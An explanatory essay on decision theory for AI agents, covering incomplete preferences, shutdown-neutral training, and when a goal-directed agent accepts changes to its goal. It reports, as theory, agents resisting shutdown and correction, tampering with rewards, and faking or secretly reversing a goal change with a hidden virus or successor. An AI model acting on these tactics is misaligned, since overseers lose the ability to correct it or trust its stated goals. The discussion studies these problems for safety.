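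Someone who considers separability a requirement of rationality can still call the policy irrational. But that judgment would not help predict what an artificial agent will do, because an agent can make a plan and stick to it whether or not doing so is rational.

### Trading across a gap

Some critics reply that when an agent has no preference between two options, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, since the agent won't object. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. The trader replaces A with C for free, then charges a penny to replace C with B and another to replace B with A. The agent has A again and is two pennies poorer.

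Thornley's proof doesn't cover this agent, because the agent's strict preferences aren't transitive. Once it holds C, it prefers each of the next two trades to refusing, so following the policy would mean acting against a preference. But by looking ahead, the agent can predict that accepting C will lead to A minus two pennies, which it likes less than A, so it refuses the first swap.

The critics also assume that someone with no preference will agree to any trade. But a person with no preference between the egg and the album may accept or refuse a swap, and can consider the other trades in the series when deciding.

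### Utility functions that must all agree

A set of utility functions can often describe an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent prefers one option to another if no function in the set ranks the first option lower and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank the first option higher and others rank it lower, the agent has a preferential gap between the two.

Suppose the person with the egg and the album has two functions. The first gives more weight to market value, and the second to memories.

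| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 4 |
| Egg and $1 | 10.01 | 4.01 |
| Album | 4 | 10 |
| Grandmother's ring | 6 | 6 |
| Coin toss for the egg or the album | 7 | 7 |

Both functions rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, so the person prefers the egg with the dollar. The functions rank the album and the egg in opposite orders, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. The rankings stop conflicting only when the added money raises the egg's score on the second function from 4 to at least 10.

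This kind of representation follows from the usual axioms without Completeness. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau starts from the axioms of Aumann and Frank Anscombe, which cover choices where the probabilities are a matter of judgement. Without Completeness, these axioms yield a convex set of expected utilities, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also in the set.

The last two rows of the table show that both functions rank the coin toss above the ring. The person therefore prefers the coin toss to the ring, which is odd because they prefer neither the egg nor the album to the ring. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a principle called Negative Dominance that rules this out. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible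 outcome of the second. Lederman proves that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and Independence, and takes this as a reason to explore theories without Independence.

The preference for the coin toss is easier to defend if the two functions represent possible answers to an unresolved question about how to value things, because the toss then has a higher expected value than the ring on either answer. But it is still odd that the person will have no preference between their prize and the ring once the coin has landed.

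The functions can also stand for members of a committee. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a two-member pizza committee that makes a change only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will exchange a plain cheese pizza for either, but will never exchange one of these for the other. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences, however incomplete, as long as there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles.

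Wentworth applies the idea to financial markets, where traders with different amounts of wealth must each consent to a trade. A market may be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how past trades have distributed the wealth. He suspects that human behaviour, which also depends heavily on its history, fits a committee better than a single utility maximiser.

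### Whether the committee should settle its differences

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that a committee can do better by its members' own standards if it completes its preferences in advance.

In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and receive a few random offers to exchange it. Each can veto any exchange. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes exchanging mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes exchanging anchovy for pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

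The friends could sign a contract before any offers arrive. With some probability John gives up his veto on replacing mushroom with anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his on replacing anchovy with pepperoni. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net change is that they sometimes get pepperoni where they would have got mushroom. If this happens an extra 10 per cent of the time, each friend's expected utility rises by 0.1.

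Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has a reason to complete its preferences whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They offer this as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. For instance, the friends need to agree about which offers are likely, and the friends plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

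The friends consider only whether the next pizza is better than the one they have. In the comments on the post, Thornley suggests a different rule, which he calls Caprice. The agent should reject a series of trades if another available series would do at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one, and may pick freely among the rest. Friends who know that pepperoni will follow anchovy would accept the anchovy, because stopping at mushroom is worse for both of them than ending with pepperoni, and so they would get the benefit of the contract without signing it.

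Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades will come. Thornley responds that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the friends will later be offered pepperoni, and they would accept it. Taking anchovy now then has an expected utility of 2.2 for John and 2.4 for David. Keeping mushroom gives John 2 and David 1, so they should take the anchovy. If the chance is only 40 per cent, taking anchovy gives John 1.8 and David 2.6. Neither choice is then better for both friends, so the rule allows either.

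An agent that doesn't know about a later offer could still miss out, but it wouldn't notice, so the loss would give it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. But for this to help, the designer must expect some series of offers more than others. Suppose it is equally likely that choosing A will forfeit an improved A and that choosing B will forfeit an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so making the agent always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't help.

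Thornley's reply shows that a farsighted agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences. It doesn't prove that such an agent would resist completing them. He concedes that the agent may be indifferent to doing so, since forming a preference where it lacked one never leads it to choose an option it now disprefers.

### Completing preferences by degrees

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that the Caprice rule changes the agent's preferences. Each time the agent chooses between two options it lacks a preference between, it rules out some later choices, and after enough decisions it might behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agrees that the agent can move in this direction, but thinks it would first need to face a very wide range of options, which might never happen.

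Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, studies this worry formally under the name "trammelling". Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses among the plans it finds acceptable, excluding any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that agents using the rule never knowingly accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, including in a broad class of cases with uncertain events.

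Petersen denies that following a plan completes anyone's preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule standing between a bale of hay and a bucket of water that it can't compare. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Saying that it preferred hay all along would confuse what it chose with what its preferences required.

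The mule knows about both options from the start, but other agents meet options they had never considered. Petersen shows that some trammelling can occur for these agents, but that it has a limit. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups, then it can still choose arbitrarily between the groups' best options, however many decisions it has made. For example, a mule that can compare bales with bales and buckets with buckets may become committed to choosing larger bales and fuller buckets, but it will never become committed to choosing hay over water.

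Wentworth objects that the mule's freedom at the start doesn't matter for safety. If an agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then pursues it as firmly as a utility maximiser would, the people dealing with it face the same problem they would face with a maximiser. Petersen's distinction seems right as an account of preferences, since an arbitrary choice isn't evidence of a preference. But Wentworth is right that an operator who wants to turn a machine off cares about what it will do next, and it helps little that the machine might have chosen differently earlier.

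### Agents that do not resist shutdown

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to design artificial agents that let people turn them off. An agent that expects to achieve more by running for longer has a reason to resist shutdown. Making the agent indifferent between a short run and a long one would be fragile, because any small improvement to the long run would make the agent prefer it. In 2025 he therefore proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. They would have a preferential gap between runs of different lengths, so no improvement to one run would make them prefer it to the other.

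Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one would not resist shutdown at random, because a capable agent almost never chooses between a certain short run and a certain long one. Its actions change the probability of each, and without a preference it has no reason to give anything up to change them.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of a short run with one paperclip and a 10 per cent chance of a long run with three. If it resists, it uses up resources that could have made one paperclip, and has a 10 per cent chance of a short run with none and a 90 per cent chance of a long run with two. An ordinary maximiser resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs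 only with long runs. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it.

This result holds only if resisting shutdown has some drawback and no benefit within a run of a given length. Thornley admits there are exceptions. For example, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch just because the site is convenient.

The training method has some experimental support. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs almost at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. These worlds were tiny and artificial, and it is not yet known whether the method works for agents with broad abilities.

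Thorstad argues that the method makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins during a run that lasts two steps unless it presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length presses it only about half the time, and would do the same even if the longer run let it collect a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. The loss is hard to avoid, since an agent that cared enough about the extra coins to always press the button would also have a motive to stop people from shortening its run.

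## When a consistent agent should agree to change its goal

An agent with complete, consistent preferences can rank any proposed change to itself, including a change to its final goal, which is what it wants as an end and not as a means to something else. In the forest bargain, the agent judged such a change by the standard it already had. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, state the general rule that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better as measured by its current one.

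If u is the agent's utility function when the offer arrives, it should accept when

E[u | switch] > E[u | keep]

and refuse when the inequality points the other way. If the two sides are equal, either answer is consistent. The utility function it would have after the switch helps it predict how it will behave later, but has no say in whether the results are good.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why an agent judges a possible new goal by its old one. An agent that wonders whether another goal would be better needs some standard of "better", and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, the only standard it can use is its current goal.

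### Ten billion paperclips

Suppose a paperclip maximiser, which wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else, expects to make 10⁹ clips. Omega offers to create 10¹⁰ indestructible clips if the agent becomes a staple maximiser. For simplicity, assume that no other clips exist and that a staple maximiser would never make any.

E[u | keep] = 10⁹

E[u | switch] = 10¹⁰ + 0 = 10¹⁰

A consistent agent that wants only clips must accept, because refusing would mean choosing a billion clips over ten billion. It values keeping its goal only for the clips the goal will lead it to make, so a guaranteed offer of a billion and one would be enough. If Omega might not deliver the ten billion after the switch, the agent should still accept as long as the chance of delivery is above one in ten.

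Häggström describes a more coercive bargain. A more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ clips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every clip it finds. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more clips, so it rewrites its goal.

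The example came from an exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why such an intelligent agent wouldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that an agent which changed its goal for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making clips until it found a worthier aim. A true paperclip maximiser will give up its goal if doing so produces enough clips, but not because of an argument about the value of ecosystems.

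Häggström adds that the kidnapped agent should obey according to both classical decision theories, causal and evidential, but apparently not according to functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. Functional decision theory is partly meant to protect agents from blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that predictably ignores threats. This gives the agent a reason to defy the kidnapper but not to turn down the staple offer, because Omega does nothing to an agent that says no.

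### When the agent may refuse

If Omega's clips were ordinary ones, the new staple maximiser might melt them down for their wire. How much this matters depends on what the old agent wants. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the agent's utility as proportional to the number of clips multiplied by how long each one lasts. Suppose that the staple maximiser would melt all ten billion clips after a year, and that if the agent refused, it would make a billion clips that last a century each. Accepting yields 10¹⁰ clip-years and refusing yields 10¹¹, so the agent should refuse.

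Even an offer of ten billion indestructible clips may not justify the switch if the world already contains other clips. If there were 100 billion ordinary clips that the agent would leave alone but a staple maximiser would melt, switching would destroy far more clips than the offer would add.

The agent's utility might also have an upper limit. Suppose that n clips have a utility of n/(n + 10⁶), which approaches 1 as n grows. A billion clips then have a utility of about 0.9990, and ten billion about 0.9999, so the agent should still accept a guaranteed offer. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that it switches and gets nothing, accepting has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 0.990. This is below the 0.9990 it would get by refusing, so it should refuse. Omega can't change this by offering more clips, because no number of them could raise the expected utility above 0.99. An agent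 whose utility was proportional to the number of clips would accept the same risk.

Some agents care about what they want as well as about what happens. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. In the forum post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, the writer would not want to want to kill people even if God promised to prevent any attempt. If the agent values its continued love of clips as much as K extra clips, refusing is worth 10⁹ + K. It should refuse if K exceeds 9 × 10⁹.

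An agent like this can be consistent, although it isn't strictly a paperclip maximiser, since it would give up some clips to stay as it is. Enough clips would normally still persuade it to change its goal. If no number of clips would, even guaranteed, then either it places a limited value on clips, however many there are, or it gives keeping its goal absolute priority over clips, which violates Continuity.

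### Why agents usually protect their goals

The staple bargain may seem to contradict the familiar claim about advanced AI that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to keep its final goal. Omohundro made this claim in 2008. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates it with a chess robot that resists being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later.

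An agent's tendency to protect its goal follows from the acceptance rule. Usually nobody offers the paperclip maximiser clips in exchange for changing its goal, so it expects a billion clips if it keeps the goal and none if it changes, and it keeps the goal. But it protects the goal only as a way of getting clips, so it should give up the goal when that would produce more of them.

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected exceptions of this kind. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to care about promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep part of its original goals than be destroyed. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may change its own final goals:

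- Others can see its goals and will treat it better if it has different ones. For example, it may need to value keeping its agreements before anyone will make a deal with it.
- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and it has a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, as in the compassion example.
- Part of its utility function is expensive to store and will almost never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

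Omega's offer is an example of the second situation, but it doesn't show how often such situations arise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are chosen at random, and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. An agent with this bias may still agree to change its desires if someone offers it enough.

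### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

Whether an agent protects its goal also depends on how it evaluates the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues compared three kinds of agent mathematically. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and selects its utility function, or its policy for choosing actions, for the next step. They assume it can make any such change at any time.

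| Agent | Which utility function judges future events | How it predicts its own later choices | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Seeks changes that make it easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | As if its present policy will continue | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | From the policy it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

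Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move and wants to maximise its rewards. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, so the highest possible score is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, because it will then get this score however badly it plays. After that, it might care only about staying switched on and keeping its new utility function.

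The ignorant agent assumes that it will play the same chess whether or not it uses the command, so it is indifferent between the two and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that using the command would make it stop trying to win. It judges this by its present wish for rewards, so it leaves its utility function as it is. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every action it actually takes remains optimal by its original utility function. It may still alter itself, for example to compute faster, but only in ways that do no harm as measured by that original function.

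This theorem doesn't rule out the staple bargain, because it assumes that what the agent observes of the world doesn't depend on changes the agent makes inside itself. In the bargain, Omega reads the agent's goal and rewards the agent according to what it finds, so the assumption fails. Without that assumption, the realistic agent judges the future by the acceptance rule and takes the ten billion clips.

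The other two agents would bargain badly. Suppose Omega offered only a thousand clips. An ignorant agent would expect to receive them and then make its usual billion, so it would accept and end up with a thousand. A hedonistic agent might switch for no clips if staples were easier to make.

Realistic agents have drawbacks too. If the designers gave one the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. It might also tamper with the chess program to get rewards it hasn't earned, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function uses.

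### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goal, even if the agent is offered nothing for giving it up. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that dropping a goal never involves failing to take the necessary means to a goal the agent has, because once the agent drops the goal, it no longer has it.

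The "wide-scope" view of instrumental rationality supports part of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on this view, people who intend an end but not the means they believe necessary can become coherent by intending the means or by dropping the end.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argued that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and must keep the goal to get one.

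The critic is right about agents that maximise expected utility. Marian's utility function on the first day ranks complete futures, with those that have a blue wall higher regardless of what she will want by then. Another commenter contrasted an agent that maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ) with one that maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), where V₀ is the agent's present goal, Vₜ is its goal at time t and sₜ is the state of the world at that time. The first agent resists changes that would defeat its present goal, while the second would like to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does.

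Southan replied that his argument doesn't require an agent of the second kind, since he claims only that abandoning a goal is permissible, not that it brings satisfaction. It may therefore hold for agents that have a goal today but don't care what happens after they lose it. His argument doesn't affect the acceptance rule, which concerns agents whose present preferences cover the whole future.

### Working for a goal without adopting it

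Someone who wants staples may not need a staple maximiser. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers people $1 million for each paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many clips, though they would still care only about the money. Omega could get staples from the paperclip maximiser in the same way, by giving it two clips for every staple. The agent would make staples whenever that took less effort than making two clips, and it would still want clips.

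Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, describes a truthful and powerful being that orders people to design an algorithm with some goal G. It will reward them greatly if they succeed and destroy them all if they fail. It also promises that nobody will ever use the algorithm, so they have no moral objection to designing it. The designers need to understand G very well but don't need to want it.

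An agent has to actually change its goal only when the payment depends on what the agent wants rather than on what it does. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* gives an example in which your mother offers to buy you lunch if you make yourself so repelled by eating animals that you become a vegetarian, and she can tell when you are lying. You can't earn the lunch by ordering a salad, or even by sincerely promising to order salads for life.

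An agent that wants paperclips has good reason to look for a way to satisfy Omega without fully and permanently changing its goal. If Omega can't inspect its goal, the agent should pretend to have changed. If Omega inspects the goal only once, the agent should arrange to change back. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could hide a computer virus near its own code to restore the old utility function later. The virus would have to work even though the agent, by then wanting staples, would try to stop it. The agent might also build a second paperclip maximiser before the switch, or go on wanting paperclips a little alongside staples.

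The offer therefore has to stipulate that Omega can read the agent's goal, that the new goal completely and permanently replaces the old one, and that the agent may not leave a successor to continue its work. It also has to guarantee that the clips will appear and survive even though the agent will no longer care about them. Without these conditions, an agent that refuses or cheats may have found a better way to get clips.

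### Changing goals to gain trust

A buyer may insist on a real change of goal because an agent working only for pay can't always make believable promises. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

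Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make a billion clips if it keeps its goal, and a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make half a billion if it changes its goal. It can expect to make 10⁸ clips without the change and 4.5 × 10⁸ with it, so by its original goal it should agree to care about the programmers.

Miller and colleagues think three conditions account for most cases like this. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that quickly became the most powerful being in its environment would have no reason to change its utility function, because it wouldn't need anyone's trust.

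An agent can also gain by becoming harder to bargain with. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly rewrites itself to prefer nothing to any share below $80, the other will probably give it $80. But if both do this, neither gets anything. In another example, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who want to hurt it, so it openly changes its utility function to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which serves its original goal of making paperclips.

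Miller and colleagues argue that fierce competition could push this much further. They imagine many agents that barely have enough resources to survive and must win one another's cooperation to get more. Let p be the share of an agent's utility function that it devotes to influencing others. If a higher p brings in more resources, agents with a lower p die out, and p approaches 1 among the survivors. The agents would be better off agreeing to limit p, but each would be tempted to exceed the limit in secret.

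They present these cases as exceptions to the strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in any environment. Their examples are thought experiments that rely on agents being able to rewrite their goals precisely and convince others that they have. If agents can fake the change, others have less reason to reward it, so an agent has less to gain from changing sincerely.

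### Can people rationally acquire new ends?

Philosophers have studied similar bargains between people. In the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, someone offers you $1 million if tonight you intend to drink a poison tomorrow. The poison would make you ill for a short time, and you don't have to drink it to keep the money. You know that you will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

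Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, thinks you should come to want to drink the poison. He calls a set of preferences rational only if having a different set would not better achieve the first set's aims. In one of his examples, you want as many of someone's marbles as possible. The owner will give you five if you come to want exactly five, and nothing otherwise. You should change what you want, because you will then get five marbles instead of none.

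This is the acceptance rule applied to people. Everyone agrees that a student who wants to get into graduate school can come to want good grades, since the grades help. Macintosh's claim is more surprising because you get the marbles for having the desire, not for anything it leads you to do.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is then rational to drink the poison. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act leaves you worse off. Derek Parfit disagreed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him so irrational that threats no longer influence him. Parfit called this rational irrationality, because it is rational for the man to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

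Macintosh doesn't need Gauthier's principle. If you really have come to want to drink the poison by tomorrow, drinking it serves the preferences you have then, so it is rational under the ordinary theory of rational choice. Parfit's example doesn't count against this, because the drug damages the man's reasoning, whereas someone who acquires a new goal can pursue it with perfect logic. Likewise, the staple maximiser is rational both in switching goals and in making staples afterwards, although the switch is rational under its old utility function and the staple-making under its new one.

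One objection is that a rational person shouldn't acquire a preference they know will be frustrated. Suppose the owner will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, and will then force you to keep them. Macintosh says you should still agree, because you want marbles when you make the choice. He argues that you can't always take your future preferences into account. If you now prefer to spend your money on films but will later prefer to have bought a house, choosing by both preferences would mean ranking each option above the other.

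That argument is incomplete, because a person could give some weight to each preference and arrive at a single ranking. His other reply is stronger. Someone who doesn't now care whether their future wants are satisfied needs a reason to start caring, and a theory that covers only how to pursue one's ends doesn't provide one. Most people do care about their future selves, so they may have good reason to refuse the marbles they will hate, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser doesn't care how satisfied it will be.

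A second objection is that you can't satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, because nothing can satisfy a preference that no longer exists. Macintosh replies that people reasonably write wills and buy life insurance to protect their families after their own deaths, when they will no longer want anything or enjoy the result. In the same way, the ten billion clips are what the old agent wanted, even if nobody is pleased to see them.

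The last objection is that people are their preferences, so someone who changes them ceases to exist rather than getting what they wanted. Macintosh replies that people normally change what they believe and want in response to reasons, and remain the same people. He describes two ways a Christ-like person who hates all harm might become violent. If someone wiped and rebuilt this person's brain against his will, we might say that a new person had replaced him. If he instead came to want revenge because only wanting it would deter an attack, the change would express his original values, and Macintosh thinks he would remain the same person.

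It is harder to accept that he would survive such a complete change of character just because he had a good reason for it. But the rule for accepting the offer doesn't depend on whether he would survive. Someone who wants to own marbles has to survive to own them, whereas a paperclip maximiser needs only the clips to exist. It would accept the same offer even if the switch destroyed it and put a staple maximiser in its place.

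People also can't usually change what they want just by deciding to. Macintosh thinks they sometimes might, much as beliefs change automatically with new evidence, and that otherwise they could take a pill, undergo hypnotherapy or conditioning, or spend time with different people. If none of these worked by midnight, you would lose the million dollars, but you wouldn't have been irrational.

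## Chains of offers, and how people respond to them

An agent can judge a single offer to change its goal by how much it expects to gain under its current goal. A series of such offers is harder to judge, because if the agent accepts the first, it will judge the second by its new goal.

### Gandhi's pills

Writers on LessWrong discuss this problem using an imaginary Gandhi who is a perfect pacifist. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) describes a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him but leave his other values unchanged. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now finds abhorrent.

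The same post describes Charlie, a severely depressed man who refuses a cure because it would make him believe that life is fine, which he considers a delusion. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, so even if his refusal is a mistake, it isn't inconsistent. A commenter suggested that Charlie might still accept the cure for the sake of something else he values, such as a family that suffers because of his depression.

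In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander supposes that Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer, but might accept the same sum for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives.

The offer then repeats. The original Gandhi might like to stop after five pills, with $5 million and 95 per cent of his reluctance to murder. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he minds murder slightly less and is comfortable with falling to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent he is comfortable with falling to 85, and so on until he is killing everyone he meets.

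Some invented numbers make the process clearer. Suppose each Gandhi gives 100 points to every $1 million for charity, and subtracts 11k² points for becoming k percentage points less reluctant than he is when he chooses. Taking k more pills is then worth

100k − 11k²

For the original Gandhi, five pills are worth 225 points, six are worth 204, and ten are worth −100. But after five pills, the new Gandhi measures from his current state, so the sixth pill is worth 89 points to him, just as the first was to the original. If each new Gandhi considers only the next pill, he will end up taking all hundred, which the original would value at −100,000 points.

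Each of these Gandhis can have consistent preferences. But unlike the job candidate's earlier and later selves, they want different things, so Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma fits them much better.

An agent that kept its original utility function would take five pills and stop. Gandhi can't do this, because the pills change his utility function, but he can predict what his later selves will do and decide whether to take the first pill accordingly. If he expects them to take every pill, he should refuse the first, even though it would be worth 89 points on its own. Alexander finds this odd, since the first pill is nearly a free million dollars.

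The answer may change if the later Gandhis also look ahead. Suppose there are 100 pills. A Gandhi who has taken 90 sees that if he takes another, his later selves will take the rest. Ten more pills are worth −100 points to him, so he refuses. A Gandhi who has taken 80 therefore knows that one more pill would lead to 90, and he refuses too. The same reasoning applies at 70, 60 and so on down to zero, so the original Gandhi takes nothing. But if there are 95 pills, the stopping places are 85, 75 and so on down to 5, and he takes the five pills he wanted. Foresight keeps him from taking all the pills in both cases, but whether he gets his $5 million depends on how many pills there are.

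### Stopping lines

Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary line that becomes important because he has committed to it. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

The friend ensures that Gandhi will lose possessions if he takes a sixth pill. The 95 per cent Gandhi could gain at most 225 points by continuing, so losing possessions worth more than that to him should be enough to stop him. He must still value the possessions after five pills, and he must not be able to talk the friend out of enforcing the loss.

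The oath is less secure. The pills act only on Gandhi's reluctance to murder, so they may leave his respect for promises intact. But once he is the 95 per cent Gandhi, the oath would no longer serve his goals, and he would rather swear a new one to stop at 90. He has less reason to stick to the plan than a resolute chooser whose goals stay the same.

Alexander's example of a computer game suggests a better reason. He means to stop playing at midnight, but at midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at 12:10 he will want another ten. He can make himself stop by treating the choice as one between midnight and playing all night. The 95 per cent Gandhi could likewise decide that if this line fails, every later line will fail too. Taking the sixth pill would then mean taking 95 more in all, which he would score at about −90,000, so he has his own reason to stop. But he has to believe that he couldn't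 hold a new line at 90, and he may not.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

In Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, which develops an argument by Wei Dai, the player's goals never change. The player begins with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, Omega will extend the long life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years but cut the chance of getting it by one part in a million, to 79.99992 per cent. Omega then repeats the offer for free, each time making the new lifespan, in years, ten to the power of the previous one.

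After n trades, the chance of the long life is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ.

| Trades | Chance of the long life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 64,500 | 75% |
| 1 million | 29% |
| 10 million | 0.004% |
| 2.3 billion | 1 in 10^1000 |

At the end, Omega offers to sell back the original gamble for another penny. A player who accepts has paid two cents to return to the start. Their preferences form a cycle like the job candidate's, because they prefer each new gamble to the one before it but prefer the first to the last.

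To avoid the cycle while keeping the original gamble above the last one, the player has to refuse some trade along the way. It is hard to see which. Let dying within the hour have a utility of 0, let p be the present chance of survival, and let u and u′ be the utilities of the present lifespan and the longer one. The player should accept when

0.999999 × p × u′ > p × u

The p cancels, so the player should accept whenever the longer life is better by slightly more than one part in a million, no matter how much of the original chance is already gone.

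If the player's utility function is unbounded, some lifespan is always long enough to meet this condition. Omega can therefore keep making offers that a consistent player must accept, and can bring the player's chance of survival as close to zero as it likes.

The lifespans in Yudkowsky's series might not grow fast enough to keep a player trading under every unbounded utility function. Suppose a life's utility equals the number of tens in the tower of powers, so that 10^(10^10) years has a utility of 3 and each trade adds 1. The player would stop after about a million trades, when another ten would raise the life's utility by less than one part in a million. But Omega could then offer to double the height of the tower, and the player would have to start trading again.

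A bounded utility function eventually ends the chain of trades. Suppose a life with h tens in its tower has a utility of 1 − 1/h, which never reaches 1. The player accepts 997 of Omega's standard trades and then has no reason to continue, with a 79.9 per cent chance of survival. They might still accept a trade for a much taller tower, but once their present life has a utility above 0.999999, no increase in lifespan can justify the cut in their chance of survival. That chance, p, also stays above 0.53, because every trade they accept raises p × u, where u is the utility of their present life. This product starts at 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, and u is always below 1.

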